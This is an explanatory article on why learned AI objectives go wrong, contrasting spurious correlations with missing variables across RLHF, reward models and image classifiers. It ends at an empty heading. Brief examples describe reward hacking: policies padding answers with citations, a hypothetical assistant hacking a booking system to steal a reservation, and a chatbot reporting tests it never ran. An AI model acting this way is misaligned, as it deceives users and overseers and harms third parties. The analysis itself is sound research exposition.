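# Spurious Correlation and Missing Information as Two Causes of Misspecified Objectives

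## What does it mean for an AI system to learn the wrong objective?

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. For a game-playing program it may be the number of games won, and for a chatbot it may be a score that predicts how much people will like an answer. The true reward measures how good behaviour is by the standard that designers or users intend. People can seldom write it down in full, so training relies on a stand-in. The stand-in is a misspecified objective if it differs from the true reward in a way that changes which behaviour scores best. For example, adding points for length makes a chatbot's objective misspecified if the top-scoring answer becomes a long one that users would rather not read. Adding ten points to every score does not, because the ranking of behaviours stays the same.

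A system that learns its objective from examples or human judgments can learn the wrong one for two reasons. It may rely on a feature that merely accompanied what people wanted, even though the right feature was also in the data. Or the right objective may depend on a variable that the learner, or the people judging it, never observed.

Objectives that people write by hand can be wrong too. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching tool with a small simulated world that contains pits. When the reward for falling into a pit is +20, the best policy (the rule a system uses to choose its actions) is to head for the nearest pit, and the learning algorithm found that policy in all ten runs. At +5 the learner also went for the pits, but exact calculation showed that this was not the best policy under the written reward. The fault there was incomplete training. The two learners' behavior looked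 the same, but only the +20 case is a wrong objective in the sense used here.

Researchers have largely moved from writing rewards to learning them. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Google DeepMind safety researcher Dragan (2024) explains why. Winning at Go is easy to define, but it is much harder to write down when a self-driving car may cross a double line, which is illegal in California but sometimes what passengers would want. Learned objectives, the subject from here on, are inferred from data instead of written by hand.

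### Three routes from people to policy

The simplest method is to copy an expert. In behaviour cloning, developers record each observation and the action the expert took in response, then train the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats this as ordinary supervised learning, the kind used to train a program to label photographs. Nobody states a reward, so the objective is only implicit in the expert's choices. Developers of language models do the same with prompts and human-written answers, and call it supervised fine-tuning.

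Learning by copying an expert can fail even when every demonstration is good. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a small mistake can take the learner into a situation the expert never encountered. The demonstrations offer little guidance there, so the learner becomes more likely to make further mistakes and drift even farther from what the expert did. For a robot, one slightly misaligned grasp may be enough to start this process. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success at the task.

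The next route starts from the observation that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. The usual assumption about such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If option A has reward r(A) and option B has reward r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

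$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so A wins roughly 73 comparisons in 100. If it is higher by 3, the probability is about 0.95. Only the difference enters the formula, so rewards of 5 and 4 lead to the same prediction as rewards of 101 and 100, and no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards.

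To fit a reward model, developers search for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The result is the learned reward, which then takes the place of the true reward while reinforcement learning trains the policy. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

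$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{r}(x, y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and r̂ is the learned reward. The second term penalizes, with strength τ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it powerful but fragile, since it can amplify annotators' biases, a preference for long answers, and sycophancy (telling people what they would like to hear).

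On the third route, the reward is ready-made. The policy acts and receives a number, and training shifts it towards the actions that brought higher totals. Games supply such rewards, as do mathematics and programming, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. These checks remove the noise of human judgment, but Liu and colleagues note that they usually capture a narrow notion of quality that leaves out tone and helpfulness. Even when the reward is perfectly correct, a policy can learn a wrong goal if pursuing that goal would have earned the same reward throughout training.

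### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Developers normally test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which they set aside before training, and report its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks in the right order. High accuracy is evidence that the learned reward agrees with people's judgments on pairs like these. Optimisation demands more of the model because it searches for the answers with the highest learned reward. An answer can score very high because it is very good or because the reward model overrates it.

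A reward model can be highly accurate on held-out pairs of answers and still select a poor answer most of the time. Suppose that one in a hundred of a chatbot's answers is poor, and that the reward model ranks these poor answers above all others but ranks everything else perfectly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain a poor answer, so the model's accuracy on held-out pairs is at least 98%. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to each question and the one with the highest learned reward is kept. With 100 answers, the chance that at least one is poor, and therefore that a poor one is kept, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 answers, the chance rises above 99%, although the reward model and its accuracy on pairs have not changed.

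Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because it changes the policy, and the new policy may behave in ways the old one never did. In this case, the training itself causes a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) report that a simulated robot arm learned to spin instead of reaching for its target, although its reward model had ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly. Deployment brings further shifts, such as longer tasks and unfamiliar requests, which can expose differences between models that no earlier test revealed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models with equally strong held-out results can behave very differently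 once in use, in fields from medical imaging to language processing.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what optimisation does to language models. Human judgments in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human judges and its scores counted as the true reward. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The true reward rose at first and later fell, even as the learned reward went on climbing. For best-of-n sampling the true reward followed the curve

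$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain over the starting policy has gone.

Ordinary noise in the learned reward would not explain the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues worked out that if the errors are independent of the true reward, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high learned reward still raises the true reward, but by less than the learned reward rises. A decline requires either noise that is not normally distributed or a systematic error in the learned reward.

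The pattern persists in newer methods. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, with a second language model, the training judge, marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also marked the trained model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The training judge's score on that set kept rising, to 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, so the trained model was worse at step 600 than at step 240. The stronger judge is fallible too, but if it were only too strict by a fixed amount, all its scores would be lower by that amount, which wouldn't explain the decline.

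A reward model's accuracy still partly predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy correlates with better policies overall, but that reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. In tests with *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced similarly good policies, while top scorers often failed to help policies that started from a different base model than their own. One likely reason, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, while training applies the reward model only to answers the current policy writes.

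More comparisons postpone the trouble, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved for an idealised model that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula well. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. In this model the labels come from the true reward itself and no relevant variable is hidden, so the only obstacle is the quantity of data. The obstacle can also be the kind of data, and then more of the same may not help at all.

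### Judging restaurants by their queues

Suppose someone learns to recommend restaurants from a food critic's verdicts. In the critic's town, the good restaurants have queues outside and the bad ones do not. The learner visits each place, sees the queue and tastes the food. Recommending places with good food and recommending places with a queue fit the verdicts equally well. If the learner settles on the queue, the fault is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the true reward that holds in the training data but not because the feature matters. The rule works until the learner moves to a town with slow kitchens, where a long queue can mean slow service rather than good food. Veeraraghavan and Debo (2009) analyse this ambiguity mathematically in *Joining Longer Queues*. Because the learner could already taste the food, a few verdicts on restaurants with good food and no queue,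 or bad food and a long one, would have been enough to show which rule was right.

If the learner has the same verdicts but can no longer taste the food and sees each restaurant only from across the street, the queue is the best clue available, and using it is reasonable. Yet a good restaurant with a queue looks just like a slow one with a queue, so no rule based only on the view from the street can recommend one and reject the other. Seeing a thousand more restaurants would help the learner estimate how often queues mislead, but it would still be wrong that often. The problem is missing information, which means that the learner can't observe a variable on which the true reward depends. The learner needs to taste the food, or at least have some information about how fast the kitchen works.

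*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which further observations add no information. A hundred diners choose in turn between restaurants A and B. The odds favour A by 51 to 49, and each diner also has an equally reliable private hint. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the diner whose hint favours A chooses first. The second diner infers that the first had a hint for A, which cancels her own hint for B, so she goes by the odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her hint, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All hundred end up at A, although their hints together make it practically certain that B is better. More diners would not help, because their choices would not reveal their hints either.

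Both faults also occur in AI training. In a case of spurious correlation, people may like an answer that happens to contain emojis, and the reward model may then learn to reward emojis, even though the content people liked was also in the text. To illustrate missing information, Dragan imagines a user who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces the name on someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees the booking and gives a thumbs up without knowing how the assistant got it.

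To repair a learned objective, one therefore has to know whether the learner needs different examples or a variable it has never had. A held-out test cannot settle this, since both restaurant learners could match all of the critic's verdicts in the critic's own town. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robotics study, contains a small case of each problem. When the examples only corrected the robot's movements, no model learned that the laptop was the relevant object, and all of them gave high values to the area where the laptop and a cup had first stood. Examples in which the laptop moved elsewhere let one model learn roughly the right feature. In another test, a different model could not learn the right values from such changes to the scene because its input lacked enough information about where things were.

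## How does a misleading correlation differ from a missing variable?

A learner can end up judging restaurants by their queues whether it tastes the food or only watches from across the street. Tien and colleagues show the difference between these cases with two causal diagrams, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A changes B. In the first diagram, the true reward r depends only on features x, which the learner observes. The learner also observes nuisance features z, which don't affect the reward but may correlate with x, either because x and z share a cause or because of how someone collected the data. The second diagram adds features u, which affect the true reward but which the learner never observes.

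$$\text{Nuisance features:}\quad x \rightarrow r \rightarrow \text{preferences}, \quad z \text{ may correlate with } x$$

$$\text{Hidden features:}\quad (x, u) \rightarrow r \rightarrow \text{preferences}, \quad \text{the learner sees only } x \text{ and } z$$

In both diagrams, noise and bias in people's judgment also affect the preferences. The food is x and the queue is z for the learner at the table, but the food is u for the learner across the street.

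The two situations differ in how much more data can help, and a small numerical example makes this visible.

### When the right variable is in the data

Suppose people want clear answers from a chatbot, so the true reward is clarity alone, x. Clear answers also tend to have many headings, z. We measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume the learner receives the true reward of each answer as a number rather than a comparison. It predicts the reward as a weighted sum of clarity and headings, and the right weights are 1 for clarity and 0 for headings.

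Many learning methods add a penalty on large weights to avoid fitting noise. In ridge regression, the learner minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x - w_x x - w_z z)^2\right] + \lambda\,(w_x^2 + w_z^2)$$

With λ = 0.1, the resulting weights are 0.725 on clarity and 0.225 on headings. The right weights would predict every reward perfectly but have a penalty of 0.1. Splitting the weight introduces a mean squared error of 0.015 but reduces the penalty to 0.058, because the squares of two moderate weights add up to less than the square of one large weight. The total is 0.073, lower than the 0.1 for the right weights.

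The penalty is often a fixed amount for the whole dataset, so its share per example, λ, shrinks as examples accumulate. The weight on headings is

$$w_z = \frac{0.9\,\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - 0.81}$$

With ten times as many examples it falls to 0.043, and with a hundred times as many to 0.005. More data of the same kind corrects this fault, unless developers raise the penalty along with the amount of data. Until the fault is corrected, a policy can exploit it. Adding ten standard deviations of headings raises the learned reward by 2.25, as much as improving clarity by three standard deviations.

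This fix fails if headings track clarity exactly, so that z always equals x. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 then predicts every reward perfectly, such as 0 and 1 or 5 and −4. A tiny ridge penalty would make each weight one half, but only because of the penalty's shape. The right weights are no longer identifiable. As Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, an effect is identifiable if the observed data determine it uniquely under explicit assumptions.

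*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup, with a bowl beside the cup in every demonstration. Infinitely many sets of weights on cup and bowl reproduce the demonstrated movements, but these weights produce different movements once someone moves the bowl. This happens only when some inputs are an exact linear combination of others, so Dai and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that any non-zero correlation between inputs causes it. At a correlation of 0.9, the right weights are still unique, but noisy labels make them harder to find. Estimating them as precisely as with uncorrelated inputs takes about 5 times as many examples at 0.9, 50 times as many at 0.99, and 500 times as many at 0.999.

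### When it is missing

Now suppose that people want answers to be both clear and correct. The true reward is x + u, where x is clarity and u is correctness, but the learner cannot check facts. It sees the number of citations, z, which has a correlation of 0.8 with correctness. Clarity is independent of both. The best linear prediction of the reward from x and z is x + 0.8z. Answers with citations one standard deviation above average are, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above average in correctness, and the fitted weights assign that difference to the citations. Training on a million more answers would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

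Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives it from Cochran's formula, which compares a regression that includes u with one that leaves it out:

$$\tilde{w}_z = w_z + \delta\, w_u$$

Here w_z and w_u are the weights when u is included, and w̃_z is the weight on z when u is left out. δ is the weight on z in the best linear prediction of u from the observed features. For the citations, this gives 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If people cared twice as much about correctness, the false weight would be 1.6. It would be zero if correctness did not matter, or if citations did not help predict it. The problem also arises in models that are not fully linear. *Long Story Short* (2021) analyses models in which other variables can affect the outcome nonlinearly, and the right coefficient is still not identifiable while u is unobserved.

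In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt describes a model of what people buy that has no record of the temperature. Anything that happens to coincide with warm weather can therefore seem to predict a taste for cold drinks. Steinhardt contrasts this kind of error with overfitting, which comes from having too little data.

The weight of 0.8 is still useful for prediction, since it makes the learned reward more accurate and would help anyone choosing among existing answers. But it gives the wrong result when someone changes the number of citations. A policy that pads its answers with references gains 0.8 in learned reward for each standard deviation it adds, and nothing in true reward. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, expresses this distinction in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. P(r | z) describes the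 rewards that go with a given number of citations, and P(r | do(z)) describes the rewards that would follow from setting that number. Passively collected data give P(r | z), but no amount of them gives P(r | do(z)) without further assumptions.

Developers could break the link with an intervention, which means setting a variable deliberately so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Here they would add or delete citations at random and collect the true rewards of the edited answers. The table shows the weights with unlimited data and a negligible penalty, and the error variance, which is the average squared error of the predictions. The true reward has a variance of 2.

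| Citations example | Weight on clarity (x) | Weight on citations (z) | Weight on correctness (u) | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations as they naturally occur | 1 | 0.8 | unavailable | 0.36 |
| Citations randomised, old weights kept | 1 | 0.8 | unavailable | 1.64 |
| Citations randomised, weights refitted | 1 | 0 | unavailable | 1 |
| Correctness added as an input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

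Refitting on the edited answers removes the false weight on citations but raises the error variance from 0.36 to 1, because citations no longer carry information about correctness and no other input replaces them. Padding an answer with citations no longer raises its score, but the refitted model will still rank a clear but false answer above a true one that is slightly less clear. Adding correctness as an input solves both problems, even if nobody randomises the citations, because citations predict nothing further once correctness is known.

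A test on ordinary held-out answers would mislead developers here, because the model with the false weight has the lower error. Even a model with zero error could be missing a variable. If citations tracked correctness exactly, the error would be zero and the false weight would be 1.

Some cases lie between the two examples. Suppose the learner in the headings example receives only an imprecise clarity score, whose random measurement error has a variance of 0.1. With unlimited data and no penalty, the weights settle at about 0.66 on the score and 0.31 on headings. The data include a measure of clarity, but some of the information about clarity is missing. Headings help to make up for that, so they keep their false weight however much data the learner receives.

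When people give comparisons instead of numbers, a hidden variable can distort the learned reward even if it is uncorrelated with the visible features. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 on visible features, while hidden features add 2 to A's advantage half the time and subtract 2 the other half. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer A with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, or 0.61 overall. A reward model given only the visible features would fit the 0.61 with a reward difference of 0.45, less than half the true value. Steinhardt also notes that a model can account for an unrecorded influence by moving the options' values closer together.

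### Conditions for learning from recorded choices

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out general conditions under which preference data reveal what people would choose. They start from potential outcomes. For any prompt and pair of answers, there is a choice that a given person would make on seeing them, even if that person never does. Let T stand for the texts that a person actually saw, and L(t) for the choice the person would make on seeing texts t. Unconfoundedness requires that

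$$L(t) \perp T \quad \text{for every } t$$

In words, which texts people saw must be independent of how they would judge any given texts. Positivity requires that every t had some chance of appearing, so that 0 < P(T = t) < 1. If both conditions hold, and each recorded label L is the choice the person would make on the texts shown, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(t)] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid T = t]$$

The average recorded choice for a given set of texts is then the average choice the whole population would make on seeing them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this average also determines the difference between the two answers' rewards.

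Unconfoundedness easily fails when people judge answers to their own prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics and receive answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other users do. If nobody records who is an expert, the data make jargon look more popular than it is.

Positivity cannot hold for whole texts, since no dataset contains every possible answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features. They assume that a limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward, a condition they call sufficiency. They then require every combination of those features to have a nonzero probability. If a combination is rare, as with answers that are both thorough and brief, the data contain little evidence of how people would value it. Positivity is also known as overlap, but they use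 that name only for the version that must hold within each group of users.

A misleading correlation reduces overlap but eliminates it only when the correlation is perfect. When clarity and headings have a correlation of 0.9, clear answers without headings are rare but still occur, so the right weights can be identified. If a model learns the wrong weights, the cause is the learning method or the amount of data.

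A missing variable violates unconfoundedness if it affects the reward and is correlated with something the learner observes. For example, well-cited answers are more often correct, so comparing them with poorly cited answers partly compares correct answers with incorrect ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would class the omission of correctness as a failure of sufficiency, because correctness is a feature of the text and they reserve unconfoundedness for facts about the person judging. Omitting either kind of variable biases the learned reward in the same way. Randomising the citations removes the bias but gives the learner no information about correctness, which is why the weights in the table are then correct but large errors remain.

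These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker conditions can be enough, particularly when the data come from several environments.

### Why the same words describe both faults

Much of the confusion comes from the word "confounder", which in causal inference means a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which correlate because both vary with the phase of the moon, although changing the tide would not brighten the sky. A learner that predicts brightness from records of both the tide and the moon can learn to ignore the tide, given enough nights, but a learner with no record of the moon will keep relying on the tide however many nights go by. The link between tide and brightness is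 a spurious correlation and the moon is a confounder in both cases, but only the second learner lacks information.

Definitions in the machine-learning literature often cover both situations. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as a link that is coincidental or "confounded by an external variable", whether or not anyone recorded that variable. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), notes that many papers use "confounder" for the misleading cue itself. In its running example, a program sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds and relies on the background. The bird's characteristics are the confounder in the causal sense, because they determine both its habitat and its correct label, and they are visible in the photograph. The survey recommends calling the background a shortcut rather than a confounder.

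Research on learning from past decisions also describes each problem in terms of the other. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) considers an earlier decision-maker who acted on information missing from the dataset. It describes the result as a spurious association between actions and rewards, which is a symptom of the missing variable. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) does the reverse for causal confusion, where an imitator relies on a correlate of the right feature. Earlier work on causal confusion implicitly assumed that nothing relevant was hidden, but this paper models the same correlation as the effect of a hidden confounder.

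The remedy depends on whether the learner's inputs include the variable that explains the correlation. If they do, better training or more varied examples can correct the weight the learner wrongly gives to the correlated feature. If they don't, the variable's absence has caused both the misleading correlation and the missing information, and removing the correlation fixes only the first.

A diagram of the problem can leave out the possibility of a missing variable. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the factors encoded in the prompt and response into those that matter for the reward and those that do not, such as length, and proposes a method to filter out the latter. Its diagram includes no factor outside the text. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the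 variables that matter can be recovered from data even if nobody has labelled them. The proof assumes that those variables helped to generate the text the learner reads, so it does not solve the missing-variable problem. For example, a chatbot's answer may contain no trace of whether it really ran the tests it reports.

### Who lacks the information?

In the examples so far, the learner lacked a variable. The evaluator, the record of who judged, or the policy can also lack information, and the consequences depend on which one does.

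When only the learner lacks a variable, the people who made the decisions may have known it but not recorded it. Shao and colleagues give the example of airline ticket pricing, where staff set profit margins with seasonal patterns and upcoming events in mind, but the dataset contains neither. Anything that only the staff could see acts as a hidden confounder for a program that imitates them. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) makes the same point about imitation in general. In such cases, recording the variable can repair the objective.

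If the evaluator lacks the missing information too, recording it for the learner is not enough. Suppose the food critic never sees the kitchen and gives high marks to a restaurant with mice in it. A learner with full inspection reports would find that mice make no difference to her verdicts, and it would learn to ignore them. The labels come from her verdicts and are wrong, so she has to see the kitchen before more data can help the learner. Frauen and colleagues describe a similar case with an automated judge. If the judge favours long answers and there are no unbiased human labels to compare it with, judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise.

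An evaluator can also have the information in front of her without taking it in. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models choices as depending on the rewards, how much attention the evaluator gives to the difference between them, and a default tendency to pick one of the options. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model with full attention, A's reward is higher by 1. But people could also choose A that often if the difference were 4 and they gave it only a quarter of their attention, or if there were no difference and they had a habit of choosing whatever looks like A. The paper proves that, without further restrictions, any proposed set of rewards can reproduce the recorded choices exactly with suitable defaults. Using a larger reward model or collecting more comparisons of the same kind therefore cannot show which set is right.

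A dataset may not record who made each judgment, even if every evaluator was fully informed. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but B is everyone's second choice in the first and C in the second, so the best compromise differs. If each comparison comes from a different unnamed person, we cannot tell from the data which population we have. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that such pairwise data identify only the overall probability of each choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal the hidden types of annotator, and that identifying these types requires people to rank at least three answers.

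A policy can lack information even though its objective is right. A restaurant guide may know that only the food matters but have to choose from across the street, where it can't judge the food. A better view would prevent some of its mistakes without any change to its objective. If the true reward reflects the hidden variable during training, the policy can learn habits that work well without observing that variable. Tien and colleagues found that a simulated feeding robot trained on the true reward did well without observing the food on its spoon, whereas a robot whose reward model lacked the same information brought the spoon to the patient's mouth and spilled the food.

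## Why do learners rely on shortcuts, and when does more varied data stop them?

Reliance on the wrong feature is simplest to study in image classifiers. The input contains the whole photograph, the labels are mostly correct, and the classifier's answers don't change the data it receives later. If the classifier uses the background to name the animal, the right feature was also available in the input.

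Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the problem its usual name. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. In their example, a small neural network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so either shape or location was enough to classify them perfectly. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

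The same thing happens with medical images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token visible on the X-ray. Pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, so the classifier predicted it fairly well, but its accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals.

No learner could have found the intended rule from the star and moon pictures alone, because shape and location always indicated the same label. Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, but classifiers often rely on the shortcut anyway. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a standard test case made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, but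 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern.

### Why the easy cue wins

Neural networks tend to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict the label equally well or better. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Geirhos and colleagues attribute it partly to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps and favours simple functions. Which features are simple also depends on the network's design. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used the location of the stars and moons.

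Another reason is that an easy cue leaves little error for the harder feature to correct. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each image is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that 95% of backgrounds match the bird. An untrained classifier gives each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. A classifier that predicts the label from the background alone, with 95% confidence, has an average loss of 0.20, which is 71% lower even though it has learned nothing about birds.

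Learning the background also slows any further learning. In a simple classifier, each image pushes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. At the start, the push towards using the bird's shape is 0.5 per image. Once the classifier has learned the background, the push is 0.05 for matching images and 0.95 for exceptions. The average is 0.095, less than a fifth of the starting value. If every background matched, the push would shrink towards zero as the classifier grew more confident.

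A large network can also remove the remaining loss by memorising the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks in the standard way, the networks correctly classified every Waterbirds training image but only 60.0% of new images in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Collecting more photographs in the same way would add exceptions, but they would still make up 5% of the total, so using the background would reduce the average loss by just as much.

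### Three ways to reduce reliance on the background

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight to the exceptions. Developers first name the suspected cue and sort the training data into groups by cue and label. For Waterbirds this makes four groups, the smallest of which has 56 waterbirds on land. Training then minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

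$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, g is a group, and ℓ is the loss on an image x with label y. A classifier can no longer achieve a low loss by being right only about the common groups.

With ordinary settings, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group from 60.0% to 76.9%, but it made no difference on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the misleading cue. The networks fitted almost every training image, so no group had much loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues then used a much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the networks from fitting every image. The penalty alone reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3%, just as it made results worse in the earlier example of clarity and headings. Combining it with group DRO raised worst-group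 accuracy to 84.6%.

Group DRO also works on text. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are common in pairs that contradict each other, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut. The strong penalty did not help on this dataset, but stopping training early did. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% for group DRO and 66.0% without it.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed, doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It needs data from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals, and a record of which example came from where. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape does not. IRM looks for features on which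 the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. The practical version minimises

$$\sum_{e} \left( R^{e}(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w}\, R^{e}(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2_{\,w=1} \right)$$

where Φ is the classifier's output before it becomes a probability, and Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The second term is zero if making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any environment. A classifier that relies on grass cannot meet this condition, because the right level of confidence differs between the two countries.

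Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on coloured handwritten digits. The label indicated whether the digit was below five, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, and a classifier given greyscale digits reached 73.0% in the test.

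Group DRO would not have solved this problem with the two environments as its groups, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under certain mathematical conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss gives a solution that also fits some weighted average of the environments' losses, and colour is the better predictor under every such average. Group DRO could help if someone grouped the images by colour and label, but they would first have to suspect that the model was relying on colour.

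The last method retrains only the network's final layer, which turns the features that the earlier layers compute into a label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a classifier in the standard way, then replaced its final layer with a new one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

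If replacing only the last layer can do this, the earlier layers must already have represented the bird, and the original last layer had given too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by placing the birds on plain grey backgrounds. A network that had never seen a mismatched background during training correctly classified only 38.4% of ordinary test images in its worst group, but about 94% of the grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds did only slightly better on the grey images, at 95.5%.

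These networks had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so they may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the right feature, an object that was harder to recognise. When the halves always matched in training, the networks got every mismatched picture in the worst group wrong. With a new last layer, they could still identify the object well if it was a coat or a dress, but not if it was a car or a truck. When one training picture in a hundred was mismatched, a new last layer worked for cars and trucks too. Networks can therefore fail to learn the right feature when an easy cue always predicts the label and the right feature is much harder to recognise, but a few exceptions in the training data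 may be enough to prevent this.

### How well the remedies hold up

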